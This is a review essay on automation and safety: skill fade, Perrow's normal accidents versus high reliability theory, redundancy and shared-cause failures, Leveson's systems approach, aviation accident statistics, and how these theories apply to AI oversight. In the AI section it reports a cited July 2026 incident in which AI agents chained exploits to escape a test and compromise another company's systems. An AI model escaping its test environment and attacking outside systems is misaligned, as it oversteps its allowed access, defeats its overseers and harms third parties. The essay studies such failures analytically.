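Automation hands control to people when conditions go beyond what its designers provided for, so people take over in the conditions that were too difficult to automate. Bainbridge added that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. At the handover, the crew also loses the automation's protection and has to work out what the technology is doing and what it will do next.

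Skill matters most at the start, because one failure can lead to others. In Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, every defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Oliver and colleagues think this leaves out how one failure can cause another. On flight 447, each failure led to the next, from the iced sensors to the stall and the misleading instruments. A competent response in the first minute would have ended the sequence, but once the aircraft had stalled, the crew needed far more skill to end it.

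Reason also explained the difficulty of these moments in a way that doesn't depend on lost skill. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020), an article on a specialist blog, quotes his remark in *Human Error* (1990) that operators usually add "the final garnish to a lethal brew". He meant that operators inherit problems that have been building for a long time, and even a crew in perfect practice would inherit them. This limits how much the loss of skill can explain, even if that loss is real.

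Accident statistics are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. Oliver and colleagues report figures from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, on accidents in which the crew lost control of the aircraft. Between 2010 and 2014, 37 such accidents killed 1,242 people, 43 per cent of all accident deaths in the period. Most other types of accident had declined over time, but this type had not. Eroded skill would produce that pattern, but so would automation that prevented many other accidents and had no effect on this type.

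### Tightening the safeguards again

Amalberti explains why organisations respond to failures with tighter limits, even though these may weaken people's skills further. He describes business leaders under pressure from the media, focused on the short term, and convinced that tighter controls and stiffer penalties for front-line staff will solve their problems. In his view, this policy causes the crises they fear.

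He also thinks the public's demand for safety has no upper limit. As a system gets safer, outsiders judge the few remaining failures more severely. The pressure to add rules is therefore greatest when the system is already very safe and its staff have little freedom left. According to Amalberti's slides, breaking rules also becomes normal when there are too many for anyone to obey them all.

This is the least secure part of the cycle, because organisations can respond to a failure in other ways. Regulators who accept the argument can also try to break the cycle. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator, warned in a safety alert that continuous use of automatic flight systems could degrade pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. It told airlines to give pilots appropriate opportunities to fly by hand.

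### A better checker and a weaker reserve

Even an alert manager may not prevent this loss of skill. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model an organisation that checks work for errors using both skilled people and an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The managers in the model foresee exactly how much skill their staff will lose, and often allow the loss.

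The model measures how well the organisation can tell faulty work from sound work by a quantity called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), a standard tool in the study of detection. Its square is the sum of what each source of evidence contributes:

d′² = 0.25 + human skill + checker

share of errors detected = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

The 0.25 stands for what people without special training can see. Φ turns a number into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve, and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms to 5 per cent of sound work. The checker contributes nothing while it is down.

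Under the formula, a better checker lowers the return on skill. If an organisation's staff have no special training and there is no checker, adding one unit of skill raises the share of errors they detect from about 13 to 30 per cent. With a weak checker, which contributes 2.25, the share rises from about 47 to 59 per cent. With a strong one, which contributes 16, it rises from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent. The unit of skill costs the same in each case, but with the strong checker it adds almost nothing to detection until the checker fails.

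Skill also fades, by 15 per cent each period in Gan and Gan's illustration. The organisation can replace what is lost with training or by having staff do some of the routine work by hand, which is slower. It chooses the mixture that minimises the cost of this upkeep plus the harm from missed errors, over all future periods. The checker has a 3 per cent chance of failing in any period in which it works, and failures last about eight periods on average. The table shows results for three checkers, each after a long spell without a failure.

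| Checker | Routine practice kept | Skill held | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker misses fewer than 1 error in 100 while the checker works, and nearly 4 in 5 when it first fails. People with no special training would do only slightly worse. The organisation begins to retrain at once and has nearly caught up after ten periods, so its people's weak ability to catch errors matters most when they must respond before retraining can take effect. A software company might manage by delaying its releases for a while, but an airline crew in an emergency must rely on the skill it already has.

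The organisation has not made a mistake by its own standard. Over a long run of good and bad periods, it misses 8.8 per cent of errors with the strong checker and would miss 15.0 per cent with the weak one. During failures alone, it misses 41.3 per cent with the strong checker and would miss 23.0 per cent with the weak one. These figures illustrate the paradox that a better checker makes the organisation safer on average but more vulnerable in the rare bad period.

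The managers in the model know how fast skill fades and how often the checker fails, and they bear the full loss from every missed error. They let the skill go because keeping it is no longer worthwhile, not because they are complacent. Bainbridge saw the loss of skill as ironic because designers got the opposite of what they intended, but Gan and Gan's managers plan for it, so warning them about complacency would change nothing. Someone who wants them to keep more skill has to reduce the burden of maintaining it or require a minimum.

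Real managers may have weaker incentives because other people can bear much of the harm from an error. When the organisation with the intermediate checker bears only 30 per cent of the harm, it keeps less than a quarter of the skill it otherwise would, and detects 23 per cent of errors instead of 50 per cent when the checker first fails.

Failures in an ultra-safe system are also much rarer than in the illustration, where the checker is down a fifth of the time. If the harm from each error stays the same, an organisation that minimises its expected losses would therefore have even less reason to pay for skill that it needs only during failures.

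### What the result depends on

The model depends on the assumption that human skill helps both when the checker works and when it fails. If people mattered only as a backup, a better checker would not by itself make their skill less valuable. The model therefore fits someone who reviews computer code alongside a scanning program better than it fits a pilot who needs to fly by hand only when the autopilot disconnects. Pilots' incentive to let their skill decline comes more from how rarely the autopilot disconnects than from how well it flies.

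Gan and Gan also assume that people and the checker are substitutes, so that more of one makes the other less useful. Some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable, and improving such a tool could give an organisation a reason to keep more skill. In their formula, people and the checker are substitutes at every level of evidence if the organisation accepts false alarms on more than about 2.3 per cent of sound work. Under a stricter limit, they can stop being substitutes where detection is poor, but the result still holds if the working checker, with only untrained people beside it, catches at least half the errors.

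The model leaves out several things that matter in real accidents. It assumes that everyone recognises a failure of the checker at once, and that errors are no more common during a failure than at other times. It also omits automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to miss what it does not flag. Silent failures and automation bias would both make matters worse. Gan and Gan prove the direction of their result under these assumptions, but they chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from a real workplace, so the 21.5 per cent figure is not a forecast.

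### What would count against the view

This view is awkward to test because its supporters expect good results to hide the loss of skill. They can dismiss a clean record as uninformative and take a disaster as confirmation. A fair test has to examine skill directly, with the automation switched off.

Gan and Gan propose a test of this view. An organisation would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order and periodically test each team without the tool, on cases with known errors. If the teams practised less but detected as many errors unaided, skill probably fades too slowly in that kind of work for the argument to matter. If a modest amount of training kept their skill up, the loss would be real but easy to prevent. The test would have to be large. In the illustration, a team that had the intermediate checker and stopped practising would lose about 0.37 units of skill in a period,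 while a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases has a standard error of about 0.8. A small study that found no loss would therefore be weak evidence against the view.

Proof that skills fade would not show that the fading causes disasters. If it does, people who practise more should handle unexpected faults better than similar people who practise less. If they do no better, the cause is something else, such as surprise or poor information. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, had already blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction rather than too much automation. He is right about the main cause if crews cope well once they have better displays, without extra practice. If well-informed crews who are out of practice still fail, Bainbridge's explanation becomes more likely.

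Amalberti's claims about whole industries need different evidence. If an ultra-safe industry kept getting safer, that would count against his claim that accident rates level off, a question Elvik examined by studying Norwegian railways. Continued improvement would not show that staff could still handle surprises, because the industry might simply be having fewer of them. To test that, investigators would have to track disturbances, including those that ended harmlessly, and find out whether people contained a smaller share of equally difficult ones each time the rules became stricter.

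## The dispute over whether organisations can prevent rare disasters

Bainbridge and Amalberti blamed lost skill and lost familiarity with danger, which an organisation could in principle restore. Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that some systems will have disasters even if nobody has lost any skill. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run dangerous systems for years without disasters. They studied how these organisations did it, and their explanation became high reliability theory. Perrow expected adding backups to create new dangers, while the Berkeley group thought backups helped keep these organisations safe.

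### Perrow's two properties

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* sorts systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, with little slack in which to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives some of Perrow's examples. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a replacement if a professor cannot teach. Rail transport is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in a fairly simple sequence. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

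People can cope with a system that is either complex or tightly coupled, but not both. If a complex system is loosely coupled, they have time to work out what is going wrong, and if a tightly coupled system is simple, they can decide on the right response in advance. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults can combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

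At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the operators had trained for the anomalies people expected, which did not include this combination.

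Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He compared them to death, which is normal for people but happens to each of us only once.

The theory also gives a reason to distrust added safeguards, because each one is a new part that can interact with the others. Ten parts form 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. Dulac and colleagues describe what happened at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an additional safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

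Perrow argued that reorganising the staff doesn't solve the problem either. A tightly coupled system needs central control so that everyone responds at once and in the same way, but a complex one needs people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarises this as a trade-off in which decentralising loosens the coupling but adds complexity, and centralising does the reverse. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies because no management could make them safe enough.

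### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory by searching formerly classified archives on American nuclear weapons for occasions when something nearly went wrong. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to support the view that organisations can prevent such disasters.

One of them happened on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. At around midnight, a guard at the Duluth air base in Minnesota saw a figure climbing the fence and reportedly shot at it. The sabotage alarm went off and alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun. They started the engines of interceptors armed with nuclear missiles.

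Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), an article for which Sagan gave an interview, describes how the false alarm ended. The figure on the fence was a bear. The commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth to confirm the attack and learned there was none. He drove onto the runway with his lights flashing, shouting at the pilots not to launch. Each aircraft carried one man, so once it was in the air, only his training and determination could have prevented the weapon's use.

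This closely matches what Perrow described. The wiring fault did no harm until an unrelated event in another state exposed it, and the crisis left little time to check. Without the alarm network, which was itself a safeguard, a bear in Minnesota could not have sent pilots in Wisconsin to their nuclear-armed aircraft.

In *Limits of safety*, a conference abstract on the same research, Sagan gives three reasons why there is a limit to how safe organisations that manage nuclear weapons can be. Redundant safety devices often introduce hidden shared failures, tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others, and people's parochial interests restrict what they learn from near-accidents. Sagan added the third reason to Perrow's account. A unit has a reason to keep quiet about an embarrassing near-accident, so the organisation may never hear about the events it most needs to study.

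### What a second safeguard adds

Redundancy means having more than one safeguard for the same job, so that another still works if one fails. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in every 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when the system needs them. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Now suppose that 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that also defeats the other:

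chance that both fail = (0.01 × 0.001) + (0.99 × 0.001)² = 0.00001098

They now fail together about 11 times in a million demands, and ten of those failures come from the shared cause. The table gives joint failures per million demands for other shares, assuming that a shared cause defeats every safeguard.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Two safeguards | Three safeguards |
|---|---|---|
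| None | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 101 | 100 |

If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands, adding a third that is equally reliable and fully independent would make joint failures a thousand times rarer. But if 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all of them, the third reduces joint failures only from about 11 to 10 in a million demands. If the third safeguard itself caused a disaster more than once in a million demands, through an interaction like the one at the Fermi reactor, the system would be safer without it.

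The three pitot tubes on flight 447 failed from a shared cause, and so did America's early-warning links in November 1961. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how the headquarters of the bomber force suddenly lost every connection to the radar stations that watched for Soviet missiles. The connections were supposed to follow independent routes, including commercial telephone lines, so the commander had to choose between an enemy attack and an extraordinary coincidence. Bomber crews started their engines. A bomber already flying near the station in Greenland made radio contact and found that nothing had happened there. All the routes passed through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated, so the belief that they were independent had made an attack look more likely than it was.

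Copies of the same software have the same weakness, so they can't back each other up when that weakness causes a failure. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites eight F-22 fighter jets that all lost navigation and some communications in 2007 when they crossed the International Date Line.

Redundancy can also make people less careful. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster rockets had a second rubber O-ring at each joint in case the first failed to seal it. The second ring gave managers confidence to launch in freezing weather in January 1986. The first ring's failure then led to the second's, and seven astronauts died. Sagan applied the same reasoning to guards at nuclear plants, arguing that each may leave the work to the others and that managers may take more risks because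 they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

Redundancy is still useful. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that Sagan's argument shows the number of guards needs careful thought, but not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The arithmetic supports Bunn. One safeguard alone fails 1,000 times in a million demands, and adding a second cuts that to eleven, even if 1 per cent of failures have a shared cause. The trouble comes when an organisation plans for only one joint failure in a million.

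### What the high reliability researchers saw

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear plants and electricity grids. On carriers, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, which stops landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversees them. Even the most junior sailor can call off a landing. In air traffic control rooms, La Porte and Paula Consolini saw experienced colleagues gather round a controller whose screen had become crowded and watch for anything the controller might miss.

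They also saw that people followed rank in quiet periods but deferred to whoever knew most about the immediate problem when work became intense. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the research institute SINTEF, calls this "spontaneous reconfiguration". These organisations seemed to alternate between centralised and decentralised authority, which directly challenged Perrow's view that an organisation could not be both.

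Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld summed up the findings in 1999 as five habits, which the computer scientist Dietterich (2018) explains in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Preoccupation with failure means that people study every near miss and treat a long spell without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. Reluctance to simplify means that they bring in colleagues with different training who will interpret the same event differently. Sensitivity to operations means that a small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing and asks whether its known inputs explain its behaviour.

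Commitment to resilience is the habit closest to readiness. Teams practise handling surprises and learn to combine familiar procedures in new ways. The fifth habit was first called "under-specification of structures" and later "deference to expertise". Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and people share news of an anomaly across the whole organisation in the hope of reaching somebody who understands it.

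If the researchers were right, an organisation can have strict safeguards and still keep its people ready for surprises, which Amalberti doubted. But the staff they watched on carriers and in air traffic control did most of the work themselves instead of supervising a machine. Controllers separated aircraft all day, and carrier crews landed them in conditions where things often went wrong. The observations are therefore much weaker evidence about long-haul airline crews, who mainly supervise automation, than about organisations whose ordinary work keeps people in practice.

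### Drift and stretch

An organisation with good habits can lose them. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured work as moving within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the staff can't cope with the workload, or an accident happens. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways of working, and both pressures move the work towards an accident. People feel the limits on budget and workload every day, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

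Redundant safeguards make the boundary harder to find. If a worker skips one check, the others still prevent an accident, so skipping it seems harmless. Several departments can each do this while relying on safeguards that the others have already weakened. Rasmussen used the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Leveson and colleagues relate that different people had made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how those decisions might combine. Cost pressure can act on every safeguard at once, so it is itself a shared cause of failure. If shared causes accounted for 1 per cent of failures when engineers designed the system, they may account for a much larger share ten years later.

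The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of Challenger and named it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable, until the people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

David Woods, an American systems engineer, studied what happens when events push a system to its limits. In *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), he starts from the fact that every unit, such as a hospital ward or a flight crew, can handle only a limited range of events. Some units can handle events beyond that range by dropping less urgent work or getting help from neighbouring units. Brittle ones keep performing well until they reach the limit and then collapse.

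Woods also argued that organisations tend to use up any spare capacity. A hospital that learns to discharge patients sooner will probably fill the beds, so it will have no more room than before for the victims of a train crash. This can leave a system fragile even if its staff have lost no skill. On Flight 447, the crew's only reserve was the captain, who returned to the cockpit after the aircraft had stalled.

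### Why the record does not settle the dispute

Perrow's theory predicts that complex, tightly coupled systems will have disasters however good their managers are. High reliability theory predicts that the right habits will prevent them. Leveson and colleagues ask whether a plane crash shows Perrow is right, or whether the long fall in the number of crashes shows his opponents are. Both sides can also claim Sagan's near misses as evidence. Perrow's supporters can say that only luck prevented a launch at Volk Field, and his opponents can say that a commander who telephoned before acting was the sort of defence they had in mind.

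Both sides also have ways to explain away cases that seem to contradict their theory. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl happened much as Perrow had outlined. But according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Perrow himself decided that Chernobyl, Challenger and the Bhopal chemical leak were serious management failures and were not inevitable. If his supporters can blame a disaster on bad management and say that an organisation with a clean record hasn't been running long enough, almost nothing can refute Perrow's theory. Supporters of high reliability theory can likewise say that any organisation that has a disaster must have lost the habits that kept it safe.

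Leveson and colleagues think Perrow's chart does badly where it can be checked. He classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet their accident records are very good. He put manufacturing in the safest part of the chart, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The chart also left out how much harm a failure could do. A bakery and a refinery both transform materials, but an accident at a bakery can't poison a town. Perrow gave each industry a single place on the chart, although engineers can design one plant to be tightly coupled and another to be loosely coupled. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

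They also object that Perrow considered redundancy almost the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can instead remove the hazard, for instance by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, and this often makes the system simpler. So even if Perrow is right that adding safeguards has limits, it doesn't follow that disasters are inevitable.

Leveson and colleagues are at least as critical of high reliability theory. Its researchers picked organisations with good records and then looked for the reasons, without checking whether organisations with worse records had the same habits. The organisations they picked were also unusually easy to keep safe. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design because it divides the sky into sectors and leaves wide gaps between aircraft. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that the staff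 had nearly full knowledge of their technology, which changed slowly. Few competitive businesses know their technology that well or change it that slowly.

Even the definition of a high reliability organisation is loose. Roberts proposed counting the times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count is in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that hazardous work could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could have a disaster every day and still pass this test.

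Whether front-line judgement can be trusted also depends on the setting. The junior sailor can only stop a landing, which is nearly always the safe choice at sea. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off, and cannot see enough from the cockpit to rule that out. Leveson and colleagues conclude that front-line staff need either information about the whole system or a system designed so that local decisions have only local effects.

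Their example of an accident in which no part failed is the 1999 crash of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software probably mistook normal signals from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. Neither a backup copy of the software nor a more diligent operator would have helped.

These criticisms seem right, but they don't refute either theory entirely. Complexity and coupling make disturbances harder to contain, as Leveson and colleagues accept, and the five habits may still be useful where they are possible. A better test of coupling would measure it in particular designs before looking at their accidents, and would compare only systems with similar hazards. To test the habits, researchers would have to choose organisations by how they work and then track which ones have disasters, which would take a very long time in an ultra-safe industry.

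### Applying the theories to AI

Dietterich was among the first to apply high reliability theory to AI. He argued that people and AI systems together should form a high reliability organisation, and that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot achieve this. His example was the face recognition system used by South Wales Police, which picked out 234 people wanted on warrants at 15 public events but raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers with time to check each alarm could cope with that, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed could not. His argument gives buyers a usable reason to refuse a system, whatever its average accuracy.

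Dietterich also wanted AI systems to monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence and to have the power to halt operations. Perrow's objection applies because such a monitor adds another part to the system, and it could halt operations when stopping is most dangerous.

Bianchi and colleagues started from Perrow's chart instead. They judged that AI systems were already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few products connected one model to another, and they expected the coupling to tighten. They added two properties to Perrow's. AI is widely available, so failures can start in many places, and it is incomplete, because it works only up to a certain level of accuracy. To loosen the coupling in a car that combines self-driving with a language model, they proposed a screen where the user confirms each operation. Their judgement that AI was not yet tightly coupled has dated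 quickly, because AI agents now pass work to tools and to one another. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents chained several exploits to escape a test and compromise another company's systems.

More recent work tries to build the five habits into software. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) has several AI agents do the same task, takes the answer they agree on, and presents this as deference to expertise. It equates commitment to resilience with adding capacity when the system detects an anomaly. The paper uses Weick's terms but loses much of their meaning, since he was describing people who practise improvising, whereas the software carries out a planned response. Agreement also protects only against errors the agents make independently. If they run on the same model, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

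*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) treats a person and an AI assistant as two checks on the same work. In its example, the person finds 80 per cent of hazards and the assistant finds a partly different 70 per cent. If their misses are independent, 6 per cent of hazards get past both. If the assistant also misses everything the person misses, 20 per cent get past both and the assistant has added nothing. Anyone who relies on such a pair therefore has to measure how often both miss the same hazards.

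Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety also appears in the AI debate. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, for treating safety as the reliability of a model's outputs. An unreliable model can be part of a safe system if its errors cannot lead to harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on high reliability research to make a related point, that good organisational practice can sometimes make up for a technical component's known limitations. This depends heavily on knowing what the limitations are. The organisations La Porte studied understood their technology almost completely, but no AI company can say the same of its newest models.

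Barkett and colleagues apply the idea of drift to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They argue that competition puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution, that each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to approve, and that warnings may not reach the people who decide. The companies also write and enforce many of their own safety rules, so a company could complete every safety procedure and still drift. The parallels are plausible, but the evidence comes from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which Barkett and colleagues chose because investigators had documented the failures so thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. An organisation that drifted but corrected itself before an accident would probably never have had an inquiry.

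## The view that better design and more automation make systems safer overall

Advocates of better design and more automation argue that automation has prevented far more accidents than it has caused. They see the remaining accidents as evidence of design flaws, including reliance on a human fallback. Flight 447 fits their argument well, because a computer that simply held everything steady would have done better in the first 50 seconds than the pilots who took over.

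### Leveson's systems approach

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised both Perrow and the high reliability researchers, has made the case for better design in the most detail. In *Safety III* (2020), she describes how safety engineers in aerospace and defence have worked since the 1950s. They begin with hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. The designers of a chemical plant, for example, treat the release of chemicals as the hazard because they can control it, whereas they can't control the wind or how many people live nearby.

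In Leveson's order of preference, engineers first try to remove the hazard altogether. Where that is impractical, they try to make it less likely, perhaps with an interlock that stops anyone from shutting all the pressure relief valves at once. Next they try to contain the hazard if it occurs anyway. The last resort is to limit the damage with alarms, escape routes and contingency plans. A human fallback that begins with an alarm is therefore near the bottom of her list.

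Her best example comes from American railways, where workers used to step between wagons to couple them. Between 1888 and 1894, coupling accidents killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000. Managers blamed the workers' carelessness and said all they could do was tell them to take more care. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893, and by June 1896 *Scientific American* had reported a 35 per cent drop in the death rate.

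Automatic couplers worked so well partly because railway workers no longer had to stand between the wagons to couple them. Cockpit automation doesn't remove the hazard in the same way, because when the autopilot disconnects several miles up, somebody or something still has to fly the aircraft.

Leveson's theory of accidents, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. Regulators, managers, pilots and software each control something, using a model of its current state that feedback keeps up to date. If the model is wrong or the feedback is missing, an accident can happen even when every part is working. An investigator who applied this to flight 447 would ask why pulling back seemed sensible to Bonin, and look for the answer in the displays, the training and the regulations as well as in his flying.

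Leveson spends much of *Safety III* attacking Erik Hollnagel, co-author of *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Hollnagel calls the established approach Safety-I and says it concentrates on what goes wrong. He proposes adding Safety-II, which studies how people's everyday adjustments make things go right. Leveson replies that Safety-I is a straw man. She says that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything, and that engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns". She thinks Hollnagel has confused the engineering of aircraft and power plants with workplace safety, where managers reward people for wearing hard hats and following procedures.

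Leveson also calls Safety-II "a giant step backward". Industries that relied on their operators to adapt tended to have many accidents and to blame the operators for them. She agrees resilience and flexibility are important, but argues that engineers have to build them into the whole system.

The two differ less in practice than her tone suggests. She herself reports that Hollnagel ends his first book by recommending that companies continue most of the practices he has criticised and add Safety-II to them. She and Hollnagel disagree mainly about where additional money and attention should go.

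Leveson does not advocate automation for its own sake either. She complains that many designers and engineering standards assume operators will notice and correct software faults. She also attributes only a small part of aviation's low accident rates to aircraft design, and considers regulation an important factor. The case for more automation therefore also needs support from accident figures.

### Fragile when disturbed but safer overall

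The number of disasters depends on how often disturbances occur as well as how often people mishandle them, so the paradox can be true while safeguards still save lives. Suppose aircraft meet 100 disturbances per million flights and crews mishandle 1 per cent of them, causing one disaster per million flights. Safeguards then cut disturbances to 1 per million flights, but crews lose practice and mishandle 10 per cent of them. Although each disturbance is now ten times as likely to end in disaster, there is only one disaster per 10 million flights, a tenth of the earlier rate.

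The safeguards break even if the share mishandled rises by the same factor as the disturbances fall:

break-even share = old share × (old disturbances ÷ new disturbances)

The table starts from the same position, with 100 disturbances per million flights and 1 per cent mishandled.

| Disturbances per million flights after the safeguards | Disasters per million flights if crews mishandle 10% | Break-even share mishandled |
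|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% |

A safeguard that halves the number of disturbances can easily lose its benefit, because crews need only go from mishandling 1 per cent of them to mishandling 2 per cent. If a safeguard cuts disturbances a hundredfold, loss of skill alone could never make it harmful, because passengers would be no worse off than before even if crews mishandled every disturbance that remained.

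The same figures show why Oliver and colleagues worry about the disasters that remain. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade body, counted 38.7 million flights in 2025. With that many flights, there would be about 39 disasters a year at the rate before the safeguards and about 4 at the rate after them. If crews had also kept their old skill, there would be one every two and a half years. Lost skill would therefore account for nine in ten of the remaining disasters, even though the system would be much safer than before.

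On Norwegian railways, people have relied on a safeguard without a visible rise in disasters. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) describes an automatic system that brakes a train if it approaches a red signal too fast. One driver told researchers that he sometimes let the system stop the train for him. Between 2006 and 2011, trains passed a stop signal almost 700 times a year, mostly because the signal was faulty or had changed too late. None of the thousands of such events after 2000 led to a collision. Traffic managers also watch the trains, can telephone the driver, and can cut the power on electric lines. This record shows that people can become less careful and still be very safe, though it doesn't show how well drivers would manage if all these safeguards failed.

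### Whether accident rates have reached a floor

If Amalberti is right that accident rates in ultra-safe systems level off, engineers can expect little further improvement from the methods that made flying safe. The claim is hard to test because sources differ on the level. In the abstract of his 2001 article, Amalberti puts it at one disastrous accident per 10 million events. Oliver and colleagues cite the same article for "around five" per 10⁻⁷ safety units, which presumably means five per 10 million, or one in 2 million. Amalberti's 2016 slides, *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, show a line near one in a million marked "No system beyond this point".

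Aviation is now safer than the two looser figures. IATA reports one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Many fatal accidents are too small to count as disasters, so disasters are even rarer.

The strictest figure, one in 10 million, needs a closer look. Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who has long studied air safety, prefers to measure a passenger's chance of dying each time they board. *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, from MIT News, gives the results of a 2024 paper by Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, which include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

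| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The worldwide risk has roughly halved every decade, and Barnett explicitly rejects the idea that it cannot fall below a certain level. But a worldwide average can improve because less safe countries are catching up, even if the safest have stopped improving. The safest countries are therefore a better test. In an earlier paper, as MIT News reported, Barnett found that those countries had one death per 33.1 million boardings in 2008–2017. In 2018–2022, the figure was about one per 80 million, for a somewhat larger group of countries.

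IATA publishes a measure called "fatality risk", which is closer to a passenger's risk than the rate of accidents per flight is. It counts a crash that kills half the people on board as half a crash. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) gives a worldwide average of 0.12 per million flights for 2021–2025, equivalent to one crash without survivors per 8 million flights. For European airlines, the average is 0.01, or one per 100 million.

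So the safest airlines seem to have gone well below even the strictest version of Amalberti's floor. But these figures rest on very few crashes. One crash in China in 2022 killed 123 of the 153 passengers who died in Barnett's two safest groups of countries between 2018 and 2022. Without it, passengers' risk of death in those countries would have been about a fifth as high.

The improvement also shows some signs of levelling off. IATA tracks the rate of all accidents, fatal or not, as an average over the previous five years. That average fell from 1.97 per million flights in 2016 to 1.26 in 2021, and was 1.27 in 2025. Inflation may explain part of the levelling off, because IATA counts $1 million of damage to an aircraft as an accident and hasn't raised that threshold since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify. But inflation can't explain the similar pattern in fatality risk, whose five-year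 average fell from 0.21 in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019 and was still 0.12 in 2025.

With so few crashes, a pause of this length could easily be due to chance. IATA's figures imply about 31 fatal accidents in 2021–2025. If accidents happen at random, that count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 4 million flights to one per 8 million. The risk could therefore have barely fallen since 2012–2016, or it could have more than halved.

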